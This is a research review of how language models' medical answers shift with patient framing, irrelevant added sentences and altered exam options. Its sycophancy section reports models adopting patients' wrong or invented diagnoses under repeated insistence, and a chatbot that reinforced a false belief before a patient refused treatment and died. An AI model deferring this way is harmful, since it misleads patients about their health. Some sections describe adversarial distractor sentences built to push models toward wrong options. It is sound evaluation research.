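A commercial system may also have to search for its documents using the patient's own words. A question about dangers could then bring up different studies from a question about benefits, which would add to the effect that Yun and colleagues measured. The documents can be wrong, too. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a test of 20 models in which mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations.

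### Pressure towards a wrong answer

*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (Lim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether models agree with a user who tells them something false. The researchers added a sentence to exam questions stating that other physicians had rejected a particular option, which was in fact correct. They varied how confident the statement was ("ruled out" or "might not be"), whether the physicians were experts or novices, and whether the prompt called the model a medical expert or an assistant.

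The confidence of the statement mattered most. The eight models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, made more errors when the statement was definite than when it was hedged. They also made more errors when it came from experts. GPT-4o was the most susceptible. The small open models changed little and sometimes improved, perhaps because the statement names the correct option and so draws attention to it. The paper shows the accuracies only in charts.

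The prompts make these results hard to apply to patients. One prompt in the paper's supplement reports the physicians' opinion and then instructs the model to "choose the correct answer accordingly". A model that follows this instruction will reject the correct option, so the test partly measures how well models follow instructions. The supplement also lists "ruled out" under the hedged tone instead of "might not be". This is probably only an error in the list, since the two tones produced different results.

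Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine newer models with a simulated patient. They rewrote 1,391 diagnostic cases in the first person and had each model list the five most likely diagnoses for each case. The patient, played by another model, then insisted on a particular diagnosis for three turns without mentioning any new symptoms. The researchers ran every conversation five times.

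When the patient's belief was wrong, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was a plausible alternative. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT at the time, adopted a plausible alternative in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. Some patients insisted on a disease that the researchers had made up, such as "Avernex syndrome". Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted a made-up disease, while GPT-5.6 Luna accepted one in 2.8% of conversations and the open model Gemma-3-27B in 50.0%.

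Agreement with the patient explains only part of the instability. The models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations, and in almost half of those they switched to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested. When the patient suggested a plausible alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations but adopted the patient's belief in only 15.7%. The models also changed their diagnosis more often when patients expressed mild doubt without naming a disease than they did for most of the patients who named one. A neutral follow-up question had much less effect. The models may therefore treat any objection as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

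A model can be right to change its diagnosis when a patient objects, because the patient's guess might be better than its own. Many of the cases come from a collection on which even OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, named the correct diagnosis only 51.1% of the time. The rate of changed diagnoses is therefore not an error rate. Accepting an invented disease, however, is always an error.

Lim and colleagues think the cause may be training. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports a similar problem with plainly illogical medical requests, where models prioritized helpfulness over critical reasoning.

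Manoranjan and colleagues describe an elderly man with chronic leukaemia who became convinced through a chatbot that he had a rare complication and that the recommended treatment would make him worse. Two doctors whose research the chatbot had cited disagreed with the chatbot. The man refused treatment until it was too late, and died of his cancer.

### What should change and what should not

The way a question is framed can carry clinical information. Someone who asks whether a drug is dangerous may have reacted badly to it before or may be about to stop taking it, and a doctor would want to know that. The second-opinion questions carry more of this information, because a doctor who has examined the patient may have good reasons for expecting a treatment to fail.

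This information should affect what a reply addresses, but not how it describes the evidence. In one of Yun and colleagues' questions, a patient has heard from family that amantadine "worked great" for fatigue in multiple sclerosis and asks whether it will work for them. A good answer would explain that one relative's experience is a poor guide, that the trials found small and inconsistent benefits, and that between 10% and 57% of participants reported side effects. A patient whose family said it did not work should get the same description of the trials, and perhaps be told that a relative's bad experience does not rule the drug out.

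Good answers to two patients with different beliefs would differ in wording and emphasis, so counting every difference as an error would penalise good advice. Comparing only the conclusions, as Yun and colleagues do, is the better test. But matching conclusions aren't enough to establish that the advice is good, because a model could reach them while ignoring both patients' beliefs.

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model notices the false assumption in each of 585 questions about cancer. To give an invented example, a patient might ask how to cope with dying from a cancer that is treatable. None of the leading models tested, including GPT-5, corrected the false assumption more than 43% of the time. The researchers designed the questions to make models fail, so the failure rate for ordinary questions is probably lower.

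Telling the models to be more careful raised the best result to 80%, but they then also objected to 41% of a separate set of questions in which physicians had found no false assumption. They would often have corrected patients who were right. So a model that contradicts patients more often isn't necessarily better, and a test of leading questions needs to include some in which the patient is right.

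### Everyday words

Patients also use simpler words than doctors. Yun and colleagues had a model rewrite the medical terms in two of their question types at about a fifth-grade reading level, then corrected many of the results by hand. "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?"

Framing lowered agreement by 3.6 points in plain language and 4.6 points in technical language, a difference that was not significant. Plain and technical questions could still have received different answers, because the researchers compared positive with negative wordings within each style. If a model had told everyone who used technical terms that a treatment works and everyone who used plain terms that it doesn't, this comparison would not have detected it.

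The supplied trials also made the plain questions easier than they would be in real life. "Treatment after surgery" could mean many things, but the trial summaries show which treatments the question refers to. The same words would be much vaguer if a patient typed them into a chatbot without documents.

In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) rephrased formal, factual multiple-choice questions in everyday wording, in 15 languages, and scored 13 models on both versions. The models' average accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point in any of the three language groups. GPT-4o mini, for instance, went from 76% to 75% in widely used languages such as English and Spanish. The paper credits medical models with adapting well to patients' language, but the general models adapted equally well.

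The questions included the answer options, so a model could use them to work out what an informal phrase meant. Accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change, if as many become wrong as become right. Still, the result suggests that everyday vocabulary does little harm as long as the facts remain in the question.

### Patients who explain less

Health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use medical information, affects a patient's vocabulary and can also determine which symptoms they mention and how precisely. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested this by turning 1,387 exam cases into conversations. One model played the patient and was told to use only the information in a fixed medical record. Fifteen models, including the patient model, each played the doctor and could ask up to 20 questions before naming a diagnosis. The doctor saw only a short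 note with examination findings.

The researchers gave the patient personas that varied by education (six levels), emotional state (three), level of English (three) and kind of work (two). The least educated patient cannot read and is not "good with dates", so they might say a pain has lasted "a while now" when asked when it started. The most educated patient has medical training and might report pain of "7/10 severity" that spreads to the right shoulder.

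Diagnostic accuracy rose with the patient's education in every model, by about 7 to 8 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was consistent and each model's overall accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points. The models also diagnosed patients with very limited English less accurately, and manual workers less accurately than professionals. Unlike the dramatic rewrites in the MIT team's experiments, emotion had only a modest effect, which varied by model.

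Mohamed and colleagues attribute these gaps to communication style because the medical record stays the same. But the doctor model sees only what the patient says, not the record. Under the instructions, the least educated patient speaks in short sentences, while the one with medical training uses five to eight sentences and may suggest a diagnosis. Manual workers tend to play down their symptoms. The doctor model may therefore get fewer facts from some patients, as well as different wording.

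The instructions also conflict. A general rule limits every patient to two to six sentences and forbids medical conclusions, but the persona with medical training may break both limits. Without a count of the facts each persona disclosed, we cannot tell how much of the 7 to 8 points comes from missing information, from hints about the diagnosis or from the wording itself. The stable results in *CLINIC* make wording the least likely of the three.

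Even if missing information is the main cause, the models could get some of it by asking, as a doctor can. In one example, a patient with heart failure talks vaguely about eating too much salt, and the model diagnoses a stomach complaint. When a more articulate patient mentions rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asks about breathlessness when lying down and finds the right diagnosis. In general, the models' questions brought out only 10% to 37% of the information in the record. On 60 difficult cases with the same kind of simulated patient, three resident physicians averaged 48% accuracy and five models averaged 27%, although the physicians asked fewer questions.

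Conversation reduced the models' accuracy far more than any persona did. The models scored 13 to 39 points higher when they received the whole record at once. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, was 67% with the record and 32% in conversation. A patient who communicates well can recover only a small part of that loss.

Simulated patients may even understate the problem, since they answer every question and never misread a reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 people, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave members of the public medical scenarios to work through with a chatbot. According to Mohamed and colleagues' summary, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using them succeeded in fewer than 34.5%. Yun and colleagues think vague or incomplete questions are the likely reason.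 An experiment that rewords a complete case can't detect this failure, because the researchers have supplied the facts a patient might leave out.

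## Irrelevant sentences added to a medical case

Patients also mention things that have no bearing on their illness. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, cite research that counted fewer than 20% of the words in medical conversations as medically significant. A doctor leaves most of the rest out of the notes. Software that drafts notes from a recording of the visit may keep some of it, and a language model that reads those notes has to ignore it. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, tested whether models can do this with MedDistractQA, a version of the MedQA exam questions with one irrelevant sentence added to each.

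### Jokes and other people's illnesses

For each question, GPT-4o took a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong option and wrote a sentence that used the term without describing the patient's condition. In one version of the test, the sentence used the term in a non-literal sense, and in the other it attributed a condition to someone other than the patient, such as a relative or a pet.

In one question with an added non-literal sentence, a six-year-old boy has painful urination and red urine, and the task is to identify the kind of virus responsible. In the added sentence, the boy jokes that his favourite mystery novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, "even though Parvovirus is not typically associated with UTIs" (urinary tract infections). The usual viral cause of these symptoms, adenovirus, has double-stranded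 DNA.

Another question describes a man found on the floor outside his apartment, drowsy and slurring his words, with little alcohol in his blood. In the added sentence, his aunt has a friend who carries candy because the friend has low blood sugar. GPT-4o treated the candy as evidence that the man himself had low blood sugar, and chose that option. The answer is wrong, but it might do little harm in a real emergency department, because staff would check the blood sugar of any patient in this state.

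### Which models lost accuracy

Both kinds of sentence lowered accuracy in all 29 models, by 1.3 to 17.9 percentage points. The table gives the average loss for each group of models.

| Models | Number tested | Loss with non-literal sentence (points) | Loss with someone else's condition (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, general | 18 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Open, medical | 3 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

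For a single model, a loss of 1.3 points could be due to chance, but chance would not lower the score of every model.

Models that did better on the original questions lost less accuracy. The correlation between baseline accuracy and robustness was 0.76 for non-literal sentences and 0.70 for other people's conditions. This pattern was not guaranteed, since a model with more correct answers also has more to lose. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that the proprietary models' smaller losses may simply reflect their higher baseline scores. In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (2025), Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues added non-literal sentences to 2,904 neurosurgery board questions and found the pattern again. The proprietary models lost between 1.4% and 6.7%, while the largest loss among the 28 models was 20.4%.

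In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) later tested two small models and found that an irrelevant sentence mostly changes answers on which the model was nearly undecided. They took the questions that a model had first answered correctly and ranked them by how far the correct option led the wrong option that the sentence was meant to promote. The sentence switched 57% to 78% of answers to that wrong option in the quarter with the narrowest lead, and 10% to 25% in the quarter with the widest. A stronger model is probably nearly undecided on fewer questions, which may explain why irrelevant sentences change fewer of its answers.

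Medical training made no significant difference overall to how much accuracy the models lost. Of two medical models built on Llama-3-8B, Meerkat lost less accuracy than the original Llama and UltraMedical lost slightly more, though UltraMedical's larger loss could be due to chance.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models ignore irrelevant sentences. In the MedDistractQA study, Vishwanath and colleagues found that proprietary reasoning models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were least affected. But open models trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model had lower baseline scores and also lost more accuracy when the sentences were added. Hong and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and on. On MedDistractQA, it lost 13.1 points without reasoning and 7.5 with it.

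### Instructions and textbook excerpts

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant information. Vishwanath and colleagues tried this and found no significant effect.

They also tested retrieval, in which software looks up reference text and adds it to the prompt. For each original MedQA question, the software inserted the most similar paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. Most models became less accurate, with changes ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. A paragraph can resemble a question without helping to answer it, and it may describe the disease in one of the wrong options.

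Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that retrieved text can distract a model much as an irrelevant sentence does. Models that lost more accuracy from added sentences also tended to lose more from textbook text, but the first loss accounted for only about 17% to 18% of the variation in the second. Selecting one paragraph by similarity is also a crude form of retrieval, so a better system might raise accuracy instead of lowering it.

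### Sentences aimed at one wrong option

To study how an irrelevant sentence misleads a model, Hong and colleagues built a harder test, MedQA-TD, in which they knew what each sentence was meant to promote. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote eight candidate sentences for every wrong option, using the same two kinds of sentence as MedDistractQA. It discarded candidates that pointed to the correct option or missed their target. It then answered the question with each remaining candidate in place, and the researchers kept the sentence that produced the highest value of

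log P(wrong option) − log P(correct option)

where P is the probability that GPT-OSS-120B gave to each option. The test therefore uses the most misleading sentence out of as many as 24.

Two doctoral students in epidemiology reviewed 100 of the questions, and neither thought that any added sentence changed the correct answer. One student thought a clinician might use the added sentence as evidence in one case, and the other thought so in four. Neither is described as a physician, so a review by practising doctors would be more convincing.

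In one question, the correct answer is smudge cells, a finding in a blood sample, and one of the wrong options is teardrop cells. The added sentence reads, "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers." With this sentence in the case, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells.

Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points with each kind of sentence. They chose the targeted option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as before, so general confusion doesn't fully explain the losses. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode reduced its loss only from 29.7 points to 20.5.

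### Blocking the sentence inside the model

Hong and colleagues then looked for where inside the model they could remove the added sentence's effect. As a language model processes each token, attention lets it draw information from earlier tokens in varying amounts. Attention runs through many components called heads, each with its own weights. Earlier research had linked certain heads to distraction, so the researchers first switched off a fixed set of them. They then blocked attention only to the added sentence, so that no later token could draw on it.

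The table shows the average accuracy of four models. The second column is a control in which the added sentence points to the correct option.

| | Sentence points to a wrong option (%) | Sentence points to the correct option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.8 | 78.5 |
| Selected heads switched off | 58.8 | 32.9 |
| Attention to the sentence blocked | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Without any added sentence, the four models average about 65% accuracy. Switching off the attention heads partly restored accuracy when the sentence pointed to a wrong option, but the control showed that it made the models avoid whichever option the sentence pointed to, even the correct one. Blocking attention to the sentence returned accuracy to its original level in both cases.

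That recovery is not very surprising, because blocking a sentence has nearly the same effect as deleting it. In practice, though, nobody tells the model which sentence to delete.

### A detail that does not fit

Hong and colleagues tried to detect the irrelevant sentence from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token as the model processes it. They ran each sentence through the model on its own, ran the rest of the case separately, and averaged the hidden states from each run. They then removed a component that nearly all sentences share and measured how similar the two averages were. When an added sentence had turned a correct answer wrong, it was the sentence least similar to the rest of the case 78% to 93% of the time.

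Real clinical evidence, by contrast, tends to fit the rest of the case. In the original questions, the sentence that most influenced the answer was the worst-fitting one only 12% to 13% of the time, slightly less than chance.

Hong and colleagues describe the hidden states as marking the added sentence even while the model follows it. This is true in a limited sense, because the model processed the sentence and the case separately and the researchers compared them. Their result shows that the model's representations contain enough information to identify the odd sentence, but not that the model makes this comparison when it answers. Some of the mismatch may also come from a simple difference in subject, such as between a parrot's feathers and a blood count. The result did not hold for MedGemma-27B, in which the added sentence was the worst-fitting one in at most 17% of cases at any layer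 the researchers tried.

The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence that a model can point out that a clue or answer doesn't fit and still use it. In the parrot question, Llama-3.1-8B called the parrot a red herring, then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells. GPT-4o wrote that parvovirus rarely causes urinary infections but chose it anyway. These are single examples that the researchers selected. But Hong and colleagues also tested a method that asks the model whether each sentence is relevant, then gives it those judgments before it reasons about the case. With this method, accuracy on MedQA-TD fell by 0.7 points for Llama and 4.7 for Qwen.

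One likely reason is that a sentence the model calls irrelevant is still in the prompt, and attention can still draw on its tokens when the model chooses an option. A doctor therefore can't assume that a detail had no effect on the conclusion just because the model's explanation calls it unimportant.

### How EXCISE chooses what to block

The paper's method, EXCISE, combines the two findings by blocking a sentence only if it both strongly influences the answer and fits the case poorly.

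The model first reads the whole question and scores each option. Let m be the lead of its first choice over its second. EXCISE then blocks each sentence of the case in turn and measures the lead again between the same two options. For sentence i, the influence is

aᵢ = m − mᵢ

where mᵢ is the lead with that sentence blocked. The sentence with the highest influence becomes the candidate.

Next, EXCISE checks how well the candidate fits. If cᵢ is the similarity between sentence i and the rest of the case, its misfit is

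dᵢ = (average similarity of the other sentences − cᵢ) / (standard deviation of the other sentences' similarities)

If the candidate's misfit exceeds a threshold, the model answers with that sentence blocked. Otherwise the original answer stands.

Suppose teardrop cells lead smudge cells by 2.0 (the numbers here are invented). Blocking the parrot sentence changes the lead to −1.5, an influence of 3.5. Blocking the most important laboratory result changes the lead only to 1.2, an influence of 0.8, so the parrot sentence is the candidate. Its similarity to the case is 0.05, while the other sentences average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so its misfit is 2.5. With a threshold of 1, EXCISE blocks the sentence and the model answers smudge cells.

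When the researchers left out the check on fit and always blocked the most influential sentence, the models lost 8 to 10 points on the original questions, because that sentence is often a key clinical finding.

### Gains, costs and a simpler alternative

The researchers tested EXCISE on three models of about 8 billion parameters each and compared it with two remedies that use only prompts. One tells the model it may ignore irrelevant details. The other has the model rewrite the question with only the relevant details, then answer the rewritten version.

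| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-Meerkat-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 63.4 | 61.7 | 63.0 |
| Original questions, with EXCISE | 61.7 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| Misleading sentence added | 33.7 | 40.7 | 37.7 |
| Added, with instruction to ignore | 33.2 | 40.5 | 37.6 |
| Added, with rewriting | 36.5 | 55.7 | 45.8 |
| Added, with EXCISE | 56.4 | 57.4 | 59.2 |

EXCISE raised accuracy on the misleading questions by 16.7 to 22.8 points but lowered it on the original questions by 1.5 to 2.1 points. The instruction to ignore irrelevant details had no effect, as in the 2025 study.

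Rewriting worked when the model left out the irrelevant sentence. Qwen kept it in 86% to 91% of its rewritten questions and gained little. Llama kept it in 16% to 37% and did almost as well as with EXCISE. In a further test, the larger Phi-4 kept the sentence in only about one question in ten. Rewriting raised its accuracy to 67.5% with non-literal sentences and 66.1% with sentences about other people's conditions, slightly above the 66.8% and 65.2% it reached with EXCISE. Rewriting also didn't lower Phi-4's score on the original questions, whereas EXCISE lowered it by about 2 points. Rewriting may therefore be the better remedy for more capable models. It takes longer than EXCISE but works with any chatbot, while EXCISE needs access to the model's internal calculations and a fixed list of answer options, which a patient's message doesn't have.

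Whether EXCISE is worth its cost depends on how common misleading sentences are. If a share f of cases contains one, the method raises overall accuracy only when

f × gain > (1 − f) × cost

Given the gains on MedQA-TD, f must exceed about 7% for Qwen and Meerkat and 11% for Llama for EXCISE to break even. On MedDistractQA, whose sentences are less harmful, EXCISE gained only 5.0 to 10.7 points, so the break-even share rises to between 13% and 30%.

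EXCISE may also reduce accuracy more for better models. With Llama, it corrected 4.7% of the wrong answers on the original questions but made 6.4% of the correct ones wrong. If the same rates held for a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by about 5 percentage points, because that model starts with many more correct answers.

The method also works less well when a case contains several irrelevant remarks, as a real conversation would. When the researchers added three more, its gain fell from 14.5–23.3 points to 5.5–12.5. Even with only one added sentence, it handled other people's conditions less well than jokes, possibly because a relative's illness resembles the rest of the case. Doctors also have to judge whether another person's illness is relevant, since a mother's breast cancer may matter to her daughter's diagnosis, while breast cancer in her aunt's friend does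 not.

### Exam clues and ordinary digressions

Readers of exam questions have good reason to take every odd detail seriously, because guides for question writers discourage misleading ones. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) writes questions for the US licensing exam. An older edition of its guide for question writers allows incidental findings but rules out "red herrings", meaning information intended to lead examinees away from the correct answer. The guide adds that real patients often have red herrings. The *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020) from NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, also tells writers to leave out irrelevant information that may mislead.

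A model trained on such questions could learn that an unusual detail that matches one of the options is probably a clue. This would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in familiar data but isn't a medical reason for it. GPT-4o described the DNA joke as a "hint", which fits this explanation.

The added sentences are also more misleading than most patients' digressions, which don't usually echo one of four listed diagnoses. Hong and colleagues found that choosing the most effective target lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points compared with a random choice, and choosing the most effective wording lowered it by about as much again. Their sentences also come at the end of the case, just before the question, where they lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points more than at the beginning or in the middle. When the researchers added as many as three irrelevant sentences from other questions,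 accuracy without EXCISE rose by 3.6 to 6.9 points, because the extra sentences weakened the effect of the misleading one. A single odd sentence may therefore lower accuracy more in a tidy exam question than in a rambling conversation.

But exam conventions are probably not the whole explanation. If models followed the added sentence only because they assumed every detail mattered, telling them they could ignore irrelevant details should have helped, but it didn't in either study.

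Cai and colleagues also found that ordinary digressions lowered accuracy in a test without answer options. They inserted ten everyday sentences about hobbies, work or home life into each of 512 MedQA cases and asked nine models to name the diagnosis. None of the sentences was designed to suggest a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. The drop was much smaller in the two strongest models, from 80.9% to 79.4% for gpt-oss-120b and from 72.6% to 70.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Neither of these two drops was statistically significant on its own, but accuracy fell in all nine models, so the digressions probably have a small effect even on the strong ones.

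As a control, the researchers replaced every character of the added sentences with a space, and accuracy barely changed in the two models they tested. They conclude that the content of the sentences, not the extra length, lowered accuracy. This is plausible, but tokenizers often merge long runs of spaces, so the blank version may have had far fewer tokens.

In one of these cases, a man's kidneys are failing two weeks after a heart procedure because cholesterol has broken loose and blocked small vessels. An added sentence mentions that he recently renovated his kitchen and chose granite countertops. Llama-3.1-8B linked the granite to silica and diagnosed a kidney complication of scleroderma, an autoimmune disease, "due to silica exposure". gpt-oss-120b labelled the renovation "Not relevant" and gave the right diagnosis. Heavy exposure to silica dust does raise the risk of scleroderma, so a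 patient's job cutting stone might well be a clue in an exam. Choosing a countertop does not involve comparable exposure, and a doctor could check by asking whether the man had cut the stone himself.

Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that models lack human clinicians' ability to filter out irrelevant information, but they did not test any clinicians. Some figures in the NBME guide suggest that people who know less also struggle more when a question contains more detail. The board gave medical students the same question about a child's kidney disease as a bare statement, a short vignette and a longer vignette. Among the top fifth of students, 98% or 99% answered each version correctly. Among the bottom fifth, the share fell from 90% to 82% and then to 66%. This gap between strong and weak students resembles the one between strong and weak models, but the extra details were real findings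 that students had to interpret, so the comparison does not directly test the effect of irrelevant sentences.

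## Exam questions that break a familiar answer pattern

A multiple-choice exam nearly always lists the right answer, so a model can score well by picking the option that looks most familiar. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", so the models had to recognise that every other option was wrong. All six models did worse, and the researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Most of the losses are too large to be due to chance, but they could have other causes, some of which also affect people.

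### Sixty-eight altered questions

A clinician checked every altered question, and the researchers kept the 68 in which the new option was correct. The paper's example originally had the answer "Reassurance". *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes the case as a newborn with metatarsus adductus, a foot that turns inward and usually corrects itself. The example matches a MedQA question about a three-week-old boy, which *HYPER* (2026) prints in full. That question's options are a brace, reassurance, surgery to fuse joints (arthrodesis) and surgery to cut the capsule around them (capsulotomy).

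The boy's foot straightens when the examiner tickles its outer edge, so the deformity is flexible. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) says parents need only reassurance in mild, flexible cases, while severe, rigid cases may need casts and braces. When "Reassurance" is removed from the options, the correct choice is "None of the other answers", because the boy still needs neither a brace nor an operation. His parents could pose a similar problem to a chatbot by asking whether he needs a brace or surgery.

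The six models wrote out their reasoning for both versions of each question. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 68.

| Model | Original | Altered | Answers lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 | 10% |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 | 43% |
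| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 26 | 47% |

These figures come from the article's table. Its text has three of the losses mixed up, giving 23 for Claude, 25 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-4o, which don't match the scores. Dolan repeats two of the wrong figures, while The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* has the right ones.

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy, but Bedi and colleagues report that even these losses were statistically significant. That finding holds up for o3-mini, which had missed only three of the original questions, so few gains could offset its losses. DeepSeek-R1's result is more fragile. If six answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If seven got worse and one improved, the p-value would be 0.07, above the usual threshold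 of 0.05. The sample is also too small to rank the other four models.

### The same substitution in other exams

In *None of the Others* (2025), which Bedi and colleagues cite, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco proposed the substitution as a technique for any subject. Other researchers had already made the same swap, including on medical questions in *Med-HALT* (2023), but Sánchez Salido and colleagues automated it and argued that it separates reasoning from memory. The new option shares no words or concepts with the question, so a model can't reach it by association and has to reject every alternative. This substitution caused the largest fall of any edit in ReMedQA, another collection of altered medical questions.

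Sánchez Salido and colleagues used MMLU, a public collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and a private set of university entrance questions from Spain. In English, the models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on the public questions and 50% on the private ones. We would expect a larger loss on the public questions if models had memorised them. But models also lost half their accuracy on the private questions, which they are unlikely to have seen, so memory of particular questions explains little of the fall. The paper also reports larger losses in each exam's original language, another possible sign of memorisation, but its averages show slightly larger losses in the translations.

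A model's drop in accuracy is a poor measure of its reasoning, because a model that guessed at random among four options would score 25% on both versions and show no drop. Llama-2-7B answered 40% of the original MMLU questions correctly, yet it lost a smaller share of its accuracy than GPT-4o did.

### Ranking the options and rejecting them all

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would keep its score, because "the underlying clinical reasoning remains unchanged". But the altered questions also require the model to decide whether the best remaining option is good enough to choose. In the original question about the baby, the model only has to rank the options, and a vague sense that reassurance is more suitable than surgery is enough.

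That decision can be hard in medicine, where exam questions often ask for the most appropriate next step and the second-best option may also be medically sensible. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, give the example of choosing the size of a cannula, a thin tube that goes into a vein. If the right size is removed from the options, the next size becomes the logical choice.

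The clinician's review should have caught such questions, and it removed 32 of the 100. But a second clinician might have rejected others, and the paper gives no measure of agreement between clinicians. The high rejection rate also suggests that larger tests that skip this step may include many unsuitable questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a script to remove questions with options such as "all of the above", but the script would not catch a defensible second-best answer.

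Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested more directly whether models can reject wrong answers. They kept only the questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exams, that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then replaced the correct option with "None of the above". Separately, they showed the model one wrong option at a time and asked whether it was correct.

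| Model | Rejected a single wrong option (%) | Predicted to reject all three (%) | Chose "None of the above" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 | 52 | 60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72 | 38 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70 | 34 | 36 |
| Llama-3-70B | 42 | 8 | 25 |

The prediction, which is not in the paper, assumes that a model judges the three wrong options independently, so GPT-4o would reject all of them 0.802 × 0.802 × 0.802 = 52% of the time. GPT-4o and five of the other six models in the study scored somewhat higher than predicted. The models accepted wrong answers shown one at a time often enough to explain their losses without a specific bias against "None of the above". The calculation is rough, since a model may lean towards "yes" when it sees a single option.

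In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with meaningless text and told the models they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply to 60% of the medical questions, the same rate at which it had chosen "None of the above".

Wang and colleagues suggest that models pick the "least incorrect" option. This tendency is a weakness in a medical adviser, since patients don't supply a list that includes the right answer. But it is different from an inability to reason, because a model could work through each option carefully and still set too low a standard for accepting one.

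### A habit of avoiding the option

Models may also avoid "None of the other answers" because it is usually wrong in the exams in their training data. Sánchez Salido and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and several of the models they tested scored far below random guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 9% of the altered MMLU questions right.

The best evidence for such a habit comes from an experiment in which Tam and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on questions where "None of the above" was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%, so the training seems to have changed how readily the model chose the option rather than its knowledge.

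This habit probably matters less in stronger models. Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o examples in which "None of the above" was correct before they tested it on the medical questions, and its score rose only from 60% to 68%.

Models also seem less likely to choose "none of the above" when the other options are plausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), a study outside medicine, "none of the above" was the only correct choice on each list. The models selected it 93% to 100% of the time when the other choices came at random from elsewhere in the data, so they were not avoiding the option altogether. The rate was 79% to 88% when general-knowledge questions kept their own wrong choices, and only 7% to 37% for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Medical exams are probably closer to the harder lists, because their writers try to make the wrong options plausible.

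Bedi and colleagues could have narrowed down the explanations with two more runs. In one, "None of the other answers" would replace a wrong option, to measure how much the phrase alone lowers accuracy. Tam and colleagues did this with 28 models on general exam questions. Average accuracy fell from 74% to 67% when the phrase replaced a wrong option and to 35% when it replaced the right answer, so the phrase's presence alone accounts for little of the loss.

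In the other run, the models would answer the original questions without any options. If a model recommends reassurance for the baby's foot without options but chooses a brace from the altered list, it has the medical knowledge and the format causes the error. If it recommends a brace both times, its original correct answer probably depended on seeing "Reassurance" among the options. The models' written reasoning might also show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only their scores.

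### People avoid it too

No physicians took the altered questions, so the study can't show that someone who reasons well would keep their score. Research on students suggests that they might not. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42%, a relative drop of about a third, when "None of the above" was the right answer. That drop is slightly larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and far larger than either reasoning model's, although the questions were different.

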